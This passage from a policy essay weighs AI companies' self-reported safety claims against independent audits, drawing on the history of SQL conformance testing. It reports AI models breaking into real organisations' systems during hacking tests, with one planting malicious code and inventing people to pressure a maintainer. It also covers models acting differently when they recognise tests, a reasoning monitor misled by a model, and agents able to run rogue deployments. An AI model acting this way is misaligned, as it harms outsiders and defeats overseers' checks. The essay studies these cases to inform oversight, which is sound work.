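The index is also a poor measure of whether companies keep their promises. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, but the index mostly grades companies against the experts' idea of good practice, whether or not a company promised it. Adherence to the Seoul commitments is one of ten indicators for information sharing, and the experts give a single grade for that whole area. The indicator for the EU code of practice records whether a company signed it. The experts received the provisions of California's SB 53 only as background. A company could therefore meet all its legal duties and still get a low grade.

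The index's most direct evidence about promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged in some form to pause on their own if their models came too close to dangerous limits, and that all four had weakened or dropped these pledges by mid-2026. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now endorse the option of a pause only if well-funded rivals in several countries stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats the change as a sign that voluntary safety measures are eroding before governments have replaced them.

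A reasonable argument for the new condition is that a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. But the companies presumably knew they had rivals when they made the original pledges. None of the four necessarily broke a promise. A company that openly withdraws a pledge before the conditions for it arise has made no false statement, though anyone who was relying on the pledge is still worse off.

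### Late model reports in 2025

Under the White House commitments, companies agreed to publish a report on each significant new model. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a report, then published one about three weeks later. Google explained that the release was experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a separate safety report because GPT-4.1 was not among the most advanced, or "frontier," models.

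Both replies depend on what the promise covered. The version that Google and OpenAI signed applied to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 among the examples. GPT-4.1 was probably covered if "current" meant July 2023, but not if it meant the date of each release, because OpenAI already had stronger models by then. OpenAI therefore had a fair case that the promise did not apply to GPT-4.1.

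Google's defense was weaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best models in the world that spring, so it was covered on either reading, and people could use it whatever Google called the release. But the commitments did not require a report on the day of release, and three weeks is a short delay. The main harm was that outsiders could not read about the risks while most people were trying the model for the first time.

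### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own safety framework. The law had been in force for less than six weeks. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, had reached that level of risk, and the Midas Project said OpenAI released it without those safeguards.

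OpenAI denied any breach and said the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). In the model's safety report, OpenAI had said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

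OpenAI's staff may well have intended this reading all along, since a model that cannot work for long without supervision has less opportunity to go rogue. But outsiders could not have known that intention from the framework, and OpenAI published its interpretation only when it was releasing a model that would otherwise have appeared to break the rule. An independent interpreter might have reached the same conclusion, and the public would have had more reason to believe it.

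Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. In his summary, quoted by Fortune, a company only has to choose its own safety plan, describe it honestly and follow it until it changes the plan. His summary is roughly right, but letting a company write its own plan would also make a breach hard for him to prove, since the company has a strong claim to know what the plan meant. The law's good-faith exemption would probably help OpenAI too. The state attorney general's office told Fortune it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

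Courts can sometimes obtain evidence that watchdogs cannot. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiding serious risks in ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, published by the Florida Attorney General's Office. These are allegations. OpenAI responded to similar suits by eight other states by pointing to the protections it has built for younger users. If the case proceeds, Florida can demand internal documents that would show whether staff gave such warnings and what managers did about them.

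### Outside reviews of risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates their risks, has read unpublished material behind several of Anthropic's risk reports. In its first review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, in which a model deliberately harms the work it is doing, METR (2025) found the evidence clearly presented and reasonably complete. It also found that Anthropic had, on balance, good reasons for what it left out of the public version. Readers of the public version could not have checked either finding themselves.

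The next two reviews were more critical. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) agreed, but considered several steps in the argument weak. Its reviewers also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. They worried that the model might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. They were more confident in their conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

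The other review concerned whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic also rated this risk very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found the survey too small and too crude to support much of a conclusion. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

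A scorecard would have correctly recorded that Anthropic assessed the risk and published the result. METR could go further because it had access to the underlying material. In both 2026 reviews, the company's conclusion was probably right, but its argument was weaker than it looked. The missing answer was almost certainly an accidental omission, but it favoured the company, and nobody outside the company could have caught it from the published summary.

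Even a reviewer with good access depends on what the company has noticed. In January 2026, before either review, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' computer systems during a test. Anthropic did not discover this until August, so METR could not have considered it. The incident might not have changed METR's conclusion, but a review of whether the model could do serious harm should have covered it.

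For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also studied AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without human knowledge. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and researchers limited to public documents could hardly have reached the same conclusion.

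All of this access was voluntary. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's governance structure, could have requested an outside review for the company's August 2026 risk report but did not.

### Anthropic's two accounts of its cybersecurity incidents

Two disclosures in July 2026 provided an unusual test of AI companies' reports about themselves. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic began searching its own records that week, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability.

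According to CyberScoop, two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them. The public would probably never have learned of at least those two cases if Anthropic had kept quiet. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes report embarrassing facts that nobody else is likely to find. But Anthropic started looking only after a competitor disclosed a similar problem.

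Anthropic had to correct its July account in two respects, the first being the number of incidents. Its staff had searched about 141,000 records of test runs. In August, while gathering records to give METR, they found a set that the search had missed, which contained the January incident with Opus 4.6. A broader search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

The other correction concerned the cause of the incidents. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in a partner's test environment had left them connected. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that the models had apparently mistaken their real targets for part of the simulation. It based this on the models' written reasoning, which often referred to the internet as simulated.

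Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software into a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it from there. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from various points in the incident, with increasingly clear evidence that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and that it had been reckless. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own account of them.

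Both errors in the July report made Anthropic look better, because they left out an incident and blamed the test setup more than the model. They were probably honest mistakes made in a hurry to disclose. Anthropic published the corrections itself, along with the full record of the Mythos 5 incident, and agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. Still, readers who relied on the July report would have been wrong about what happened and why, and Anthropic found the missing incident only because it was preparing for an outside review.

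Anthropic also conceded that its pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. Its earlier safety reports had described milder forms of the same behaviour, so they were accurate but incomplete. The company then tested newer monitoring tools on the incidents. One type, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's persuasive reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Other safeguards would have caught it, including those on the version Anthropic sells to the public.

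### The British test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. According to its *Incident Report*, staff gave seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, for a total of 122 runs, and in ten of those runs a model acted against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
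|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI was partly to blame. It had deliberately given the models internet access, switched off their developers' safeguards and relied on general security monitoring, which flagged the behaviour about three days after it began. In some runs, the model treated the exercise as unsolvable within the rules because of an error in the instructions. The August report was therefore partly a report on AISI's own conduct, and AISI planned to have METR review the incident. Outside testers can find problems that developers have missed, but their tests can also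 cause harm.

Anthropic's first response was rather vague. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes a company statement calling for a broader conversation about how to test capable AI agents safely. Anthropic's later report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, is more specific and acknowledges that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations.

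AISI published its own investigation the same day, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation, starting from the model's summary of its work just before the attack. They added facts to the summary suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then either let the model continue or questioned it directly. After about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. When it was left to continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even after sixteen additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

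A company therefore takes a risk if it judges a model by its answers to questions. A developer that asked Mythos 5 whether attacking the maintainer would be acceptable would often have received the right answer, and could have reported it in good faith. The problem extended beyond Anthropic. Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause real harm. For some of them, the result depended on how the researchers worded the question.

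The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5, did better, but it also seemed more aware that someone might be testing it, so its good result is hard to interpret. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. Independent testers have this difficulty as much as the developers do.

AISI also needed Anthropic's cooperation. The two agreed to let a few researchers from each organisation read the complete records, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive details. The results would be less convincing if AISI had seen only what Anthropic chose to publish.

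Anthropic did test its models, so none of these incidents shows that it broke a promise to do so, but its tests missed something important. Penalties for false statements would do little to prevent this kind of error, because the company believed what it said.

### Broken, kept or too vague to break

The clearest broken promises are missed publication deadlines. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments, but the Future of Life Institute reports that it still had no safety framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline. The institute says Z.ai defers entirely to government guidance on the most extreme risks. That could explain why Z.ai sees no need for a framework, but the commitments include no exception for that. xAI published a draft by the deadline and promised a revision within three months, but took about six.

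Companies have kept many promises, especially easy ones. All sixteen companies in the study by Wang and colleagues reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. All sixteen belonged to a forum for sharing information because they had joined a consortium set up by the US government, but only seven received credit for a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks. OpenAI and Anthropic did something more demanding when they agreed to let a US government institute test their models. Anthropic also kept a smaller promise. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August 2026, that it was analysing both sets of incidents in depth, and it published the results in September and October.

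Most often, however, the companies' promises have been too vague to break. Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria, because the commitments did not specify what would count as fulfilling them. By a simple count of their scores, kept promises appear slightly ahead, at 53%, but a company with a low score can answer that it understood the promise differently, and it may be right. For example, the researchers credited only Google and Inflection with "empowering" their trust and safety teams, yet any of the other fourteen companies could claim to have done so. Google and OpenAI could defend their model reports in much the same way, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

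Proven breaches are rare, but this is weak evidence that companies seldom break their promises. Anyone can check whether a company published a document on time, but outsiders usually need records that only the company holds to check whether it applied the safeguards it had promised or whether it ignored its own staff's warnings.

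## How far the SQL record carries over to AI safety

An argument from databases to AI safety needs three premises:

1. Database products depart from what their vendors claim.
2. The end of independent testing caused this conformance gap or widened it.
3. Attestation by AI companies resembles attestation by database vendors in the ways that matter.

If all three are true, AI companies' safety claims will probably drift from the facts wherever only the companies check them, and independent checks should reduce the drift.

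MySQL's unenforced CHECK constraints and the mislabelled isolation levels show a gap between vendors' claims and their products. The evidence that the end of testing caused this gap is much more limited, since some of the faults already existed while NIST was testing. This weakens the case for outside checks on AI more than the case for doubting unchecked claims about it, because doubt is justified if claims and products diverge when nobody checks, whatever the reason. To conclude that outside checks would solve the problem, one must also believe that NIST's tests made vendors conform to the standard.

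### Seven points of comparison

The fair comparison is with SQL after 1997, when vendors attested for themselves.

| | SQL | AI safety | Effect on AI self-attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of requirements | Most rules have a known right answer | Many depend on the company's judgement | Worse |
| Who notices a failure | The buyer, often at once | Users of public models; perhaps nobody for internal practices | Worse overall |
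| Buyer power | Large buyers stopped asking for proof | Some insurers and customers are starting to ask | Slightly better |
| Speed of change | New editions every few years | Significant changes within weeks | Worse |
| Tailoring to a known test | Usually means building the feature | Can leave everything else unchanged | Worse |
| Legal penalties | Ordinary contract law | Fines for some false statements | Better |
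| Cost of error | Falls mainly on the buyer | Can fall on people who bought nothing | Worse |

NIST could compare a database product's output with a value it had worked out beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing the most capable AI systems. It adds that companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify. Because such claims are also hard to disprove, AI companies could look more honest than database vendors while leaving the public less well informed.

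A programmer who tries to use a SQL feature that a database lacks gets an error message. Users of a public AI model also find many of its faults quickly, but they cannot see how the company guards the model's weights or how it uses models it hasn't released. Brundage and colleagues expect such non-public information to become more important, partly because companies may use their most dangerous systems only internally. A failure in those areas could stay hidden until it causes an accident.

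AI has a small advantage over SQL in buyer power. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their ordinary policies, and others offer specialised cover, which gives them a reason to ask for audits. Gorman found no insurer with a similar interest in databases. But this pressure works only on companies that want customers, and Brundage and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a developer that puts little emphasis on releasing products.

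Any statement about an AI system can quickly go out of date. An audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or people start using it differently. NIST's compiler certificates, by contrast, lasted a year. The speed of change favours self-attestation in one respect, because the company knows about a change before any auditor does.

Database vendors practised on NIST's tests, and some switched on a special mode to pass them. But a product had to be able to sort to pass a sorting test, so preparing for the test generally produced the feature. An AI developer can train a model on test questions without making it any safer elsewhere, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' test material without consent. Auditors could also add marked entries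 to the material to check later whether a company had trained on it. These measures require keeping the tests secret, so outsiders could not find mistakes in them as they could in NIST's public suite.

High stakes make each false safety claim more harmful, mostly to people who had no say in the matter. They do not make a claim any less likely to be true, and they may even make companies more careful, since a disaster could ruin the company responsible and damage its competitors. The Three Mile Island accident, for example, set back the whole nuclear industry, including its safer companies.

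AI attestation is not very similar to SQL attestation, and most of the differences suggest that the gap between claimed and actual conformance will be larger in AI than in databases, or harder to see. Legal penalties are the main exception, and motive may be another. A database vendor could profit from incompatibility because it tied customers to the product. An AI company gains nothing from a model being unsafe, but it does gain from releasing the model sooner and spending less on precautions. Its departures from a safety standard should therefore result more often from haste and wishful thinking than from deliberate choice.

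### What the SQL record predicts

These predictions assume that AI companies go on attesting mostly for themselves.

| Prediction for AI | Basis in SQL | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims are least accurate where no outsider tests | Products passed at Entry level while features above it diverged | Auditors find no more faults in areas new to outside scrutiny than in areas outsiders already test |
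| Claims become narrower or vaguer | Oracle went from "complied fully" to "full or partial conformance" | Successive safety frameworks contain more promises that an outsider could show to be broken |
| Attestations go out of date | Oracle's table lagged several releases behind the product | Companies consistently revise their reports when they change a model significantly |
| Known faults last if customers stay | MySQL ignored CHECK for fifteen years after a user complained | Companies fix faults known only to auditors as quickly as those that customers complain about |
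| Nobody takes over the testing unprompted | NIST had no real successor | Outside testing spreads to most developers without a law or purchasing rule |

The last prediction already looks partly wrong. METR and several similar organisations test AI models even though no rule requires it in most places, and nobody did as much for SQL. However, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on such evaluations at specialised nonprofits and government institutes, and that the participating companies were mostly a few leading developers. If outside testing remains limited to companies that welcome it, the prediction will have been about half right.

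The companies' retreat from their pledges to pause fits the prediction about narrower claims. But a narrower claim can be more honest. Oracle's cautious table gave buyers far more information than its earlier boast and probably reduced the conformance gap, whereas a vaguer claim only hides the gap. A test of this prediction on AI should therefore count checkable promises, since a company might make its framework longer and more detailed without adding any.

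The first prediction is the most important for policy and perhaps the hardest to test fairly. Auditors tend to look hardest where they expect trouble, so a high count of faults in previously unexamined areas could reflect where they chose to look. Six companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December. Those auditors could provide useful evidence if they chose some areas at random and published what they found, but the White House accord doesn't require them to do either.

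### The case for independent checks

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify companies' safety and security claims using confidential evidence, and to judge the companies' practices against outside standards. They don't think publishing more information would be enough, because some details have to stay secret and others mean little without expert interpretation.

Supporters of outside audits argue mainly from incentives. A company that wants to release a model quickly also decides how much caution is enough, and its safety staff may come under pressure to approve the release early. Without audits, a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on precautions. Outsiders can also notice problems that people inside the company miss because they share the same assumptions. When British and American government institutes tested models before release,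 they found problems that the developers then fixed.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that some AI companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly in relation to what competitors have already released. If one company overstates its precautions or understates its risks, another may relax its own limits in response. This problem has no parallel in SQL, because a database vendor's false claim did not affect whether anybody else's product conformed.

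An audit can mean anything from a few weeks of reading to permanent inspection, so Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Largely the company's own statements, over a few weeks | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
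| 2: moderate | Mainly direct evidence, gathered over months | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Continuous access to nearly everything, over years | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody had thought of | Several million dollars a year |

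They recommend Level 1 for all frontier AI developers and, soon, Level 2 for those closest to the state of the art. In January 2026 they did not yet consider the two highest levels feasible. They count METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the earliest Level 1 audits. One such audit could cost as much as NIST's whole SQL programme did in a year, without adjusting for inflation, and the auditor would still depend heavily on what the company said.

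Homewood and colleagues propose something narrower, a review of whether a company follows its own safety framework. This avoids the argument about what the standard should be, but a company with a weak framework could pass easily. They cite research showing that employees perform better when they expect an audit and sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. But staff may keep quiet for fear of retaliation, or because a bad finding could reduce the value of their shares, so reviewers would need to offer anonymous interviews.

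The proposals range from "minimalist" to "comprehensive". In the minimalist version, a large accounting firm reads documents such as public statements and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. This would add very little to self-attestation, since readers would not even learn whether the company had passed. The comprehensive version is much closer to what NIST offered database buyers. Accountants and technical experts examine internal records and systems every year, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

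*Frontier AI Auditing* has several contributors who work for organisations that perform or might perform such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. This is a reason to examine its cost estimates and optimistic claims about capacity with some care, but it doesn't affect the argument about incentives.

### The case for self-attestation

Defenders of self-attestation can point out that nobody yet knows how to audit AI safety well. An auditor with poor methods may give the public false confidence, and early standards could lock in bad tests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) favours independent verification but concedes that the field lacks validated methods for many questions and has no institution to certify verifiers.

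But a company that assesses itself has to use the same immature methods, and it has more reason than an outside auditor to want a favorable result. An auditor can already check many simple facts, such as whether a test took place before a release and whether managers followed their own procedure. Kalkar and colleagues would also let verifiers report that the evidence is insufficient, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. Checking can also improve the criteria. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list all promises that are too vague to assess, which would give companies a reason to rewrite them. The database vendors valued NIST's neutral reading of the SQL standard for similar reasons.

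Confidentiality is a more serious objection for AI than it was for SQL. NIST's laboratory only had to run a product, whereas an AI auditor may need to read internal messages, examine a model without its safeguards or inspect the weights. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is a small number for two decades of American business, although a single theft of model weights could matter more than most of them. To limit the risk, companies can have auditors work on site, split sensitive material among them and log what each one reads. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that lets an auditor run evaluations inside a protected computer, but so far only on small systems. Confidentiality is a strong reason not to give auditors unlimited access, but it is a weak reason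 to refuse a review of whether a company followed its own framework, because such a review seldom requires the weights.

Cost matters mainly to small developers. For the smallest company subject to the main duties of California's SB 53, a $1 million audit would take about 0.2% of a year's revenue. That fee excludes lawyers' and engineers' time, which could well be the larger expense, but the company could afford even several times $1 million.

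The hardest objection to answer is that good auditors are too few and too close to the companies. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators who often share friends, careers and ideas about risk with the people they assess. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, and there are already disputes over what the evaluators may publish. Anthropic has also formed an evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Homewood and colleagues had listed Accenture among consulting firms, which they rated as a group as having little expertise in frontier AI and little experience of compliance reviews. They rated large accounting firms high on review experience but low on AI expertise, and specialist evaluators the reverse, so they suggest combining the two.

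Captured auditors can do more harm than no auditors, because people may trust an auditor's praise of a company when they would discount the company's own. Kalkar and colleagues compare the present arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and could try another agency if the first did not give them the top rating. Investors who relied on the ratings lost heavily.

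This is a good reason not to let companies choose their auditors, but it does little to support self-attestation. There is little reason to think the ratings would have been more accurate if the banks had written them. The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. If governments require audits faster than people can learn to do them, they will get either superficial audits or a backlog like the one that preceded the suspension of the Pentagon's cybersecurity programme. It would be safer to start with the few largest developers, whose models probably carry the greatest risk.

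### When a false claim pays

Suppose a company could gain by falsely claiming to have a safeguard in place. If money were its only concern, the claim would pay whenever

gain > chance of detection × penalty.

The figures below are invented for illustration, except for the $1 million, which is the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The gain might come from releasing a model a few weeks early.

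| Case | Gain | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Result of the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20m | 5% | $100m | $5m | $15m better off |
| Half the gain | $10m | 5% | $100m | $5m | $5m better off |
| Double the penalty | $20m | 5% | $200m | $10m | $10m better off |
| Double the chance of detection | $20m | 10% | $100m | $10m | $10m better off |
| A moderately thorough audit | $20m | 32% | $100m | $32m | $12m worse off |
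| Certain detection, small penalty | $20m | 100% | $1m | $1m | $19m better off |

At the starting point, the gain is four times the expected penalty. Halving the gain, doubling the penalty or doubling the chance of detection would each reduce that ratio to two. The three numbers matter equally in the formula, but some can change more than others. Competition largely determines the gain and the law caps the penalty, while one audit can multiply the chance of detection several times over. Detection therefore matters most in practice, provided that the penalty is larger than the gain.

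The last row shows why that condition is necessary. With a penalty of $1 million, the claim is profitable even if the company is certain to be caught, and the state would have to prove more than twenty violations to make it unprofitable. Under the EU's rules, a company with a turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million, so a 7% chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

The 32% comes from an example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time, so the chance of catching any particular fault is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%. Over three yearly audits, it rises to 1 − 0.68<sup>3</sup>, or about 69%. This assumes the audits are independent, but an auditor who uses the same flawed method every year may keep missing the same fault. The book recommends improving the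 rate at which auditors notice faults, or choosing controls better, over hiring more auditors. In its own example, though, noticing every fault in the inspected controls would raise the yearly chance only to 40%, while inspecting twice as many controls would raise it to 64%.

The simple formula also assumes that a company keeps its gain after being caught. In a model in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), detection cancels the gain as well. If honest and dishonest reports cost the same to prepare, a false claim then pays only when

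gain > chance of detection × (gain + penalty).

If a company that is caught also loses its gain, then with a gain of $20 million and a penalty of $100 million, the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 20% to about 17%. Doubling the chance of detection also deters more than doubling the penalty, because it doubles the company's whole expected loss rather than only the part that comes from the penalty. NIST's programme worked this way. It had no fines, but a product that failed the required tests did not get the certificate, so a company had little to gain from a false claim about anything the tests covered.

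Another drawback of higher penalties is that they do more harm to honest companies that auditors wrongly accuse. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a firm that checks applicants for cheating and sometimes accuses honest ones. If the firm does not bear the harm of false accusations, it prefers severe penalties and few checks, but more checks and lighter penalties are better when everyone's welfare is counted. AI safety criteria are vague enough that auditors will sometimes accuse honest companies, so the same reasoning favours frequent checks with moderate penalties, as long as the penalties still exceed the gain from cheating.

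All of this applies only to companies that know their claims are false. Anthropic's first account of its cybersecurity incidents was probably an honest mistake. Fines don't deter such mistakes, but outside checks can correct them, which is another reason to spend money on detection before raising penalties.

### Designs between self-attestation and full audits

The easiest improvement is for companies to publish more of their evidence, as OpenID developers do. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. Companies could do the same with their own tests. If OpenAI announced in advance which score would place a model in its highest tier of cyber risk, outsiders could check whether it kept to that score. Announcing the score would reveal very little, but companies can't safely publish everything. Some test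 questions about biological weapons are themselves dangerous, and published questions could end up in a model's training data.

Random checks would add some risk of detection without the expense of examining everything. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* concludes that partial, random checks can be enough to discourage misleading reports, especially if the checker also rejects whatever it can't verify. NIST similarly accepted vendors' word for additional computers but reserved the right to ask for proof. For AI, the inspector would need a legal right to choose what to examine, because a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it.

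American states have begun to experiment with licensed private verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues list several new laws and bills:

- California's SB 813, of September 2026, lets organisations apply for official designation as verifiers, but no developer has to use one.
- Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five verifiers. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case.
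- Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028.
- A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months by verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce.

Illinois has gone furthest, since it requires audits by auditors who are financially independent of the developers. California's law could help increase the supply of competent verifiers, but judging by the SQL record, there will probably be little demand for them until someone requires their reports. The Open Group's database brand never became important, even though it had a trademark, a contract and NIST's own tests behind it.

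*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes rewarding developers for certification instead of requiring it. A government commission would license and periodically audit several private bodies, which would set standards and certify developers. Developers that chose to join would receive some legal protection, which their certifier could revoke. Competition among certifiers might produce better methods, but it could also let developers look for the most lenient one, as banks did with rating agencies. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the commission's willingness to refuse a licence.

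Kalkar and colleagues would not let companies choose their own verifiers. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and an independent administrator would assign each company a verifier and pay the verifier from the fund. A separate body would review a sample of the verifiers' work, some of it chosen at random, much as the board that oversees American company auditors does. This proposal deals with capture better than the other proposals, though it needs legislation and several new institutions. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, so they would probably benefit from it.

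A purchasing rule is the closest equivalent to FIPS 127. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits by accredited auditors, at a stated level of assurance, before buying AI for uses such as health and defence. Such a rule needs less new law than a general audit requirement, and it gives companies a commercial reason to agree. Developers with no government customers could ignore it, as MySQL's developers could ignore the federal tests. It would also do little about models that a company uses only internally, unless the audit covered the whole company.

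In *Is SQL a Real Standard Anymore?*, Gorman wrote that SQL could recover if large buyers defined tests, ran them and bought only products that passed. No buyer did this, and without a current test, the federal SQL rule gave vendors little reason to change. Governments that write AI audits into their contracts will need to fund people to keep the tests up to date for as long as the contracts require audits.
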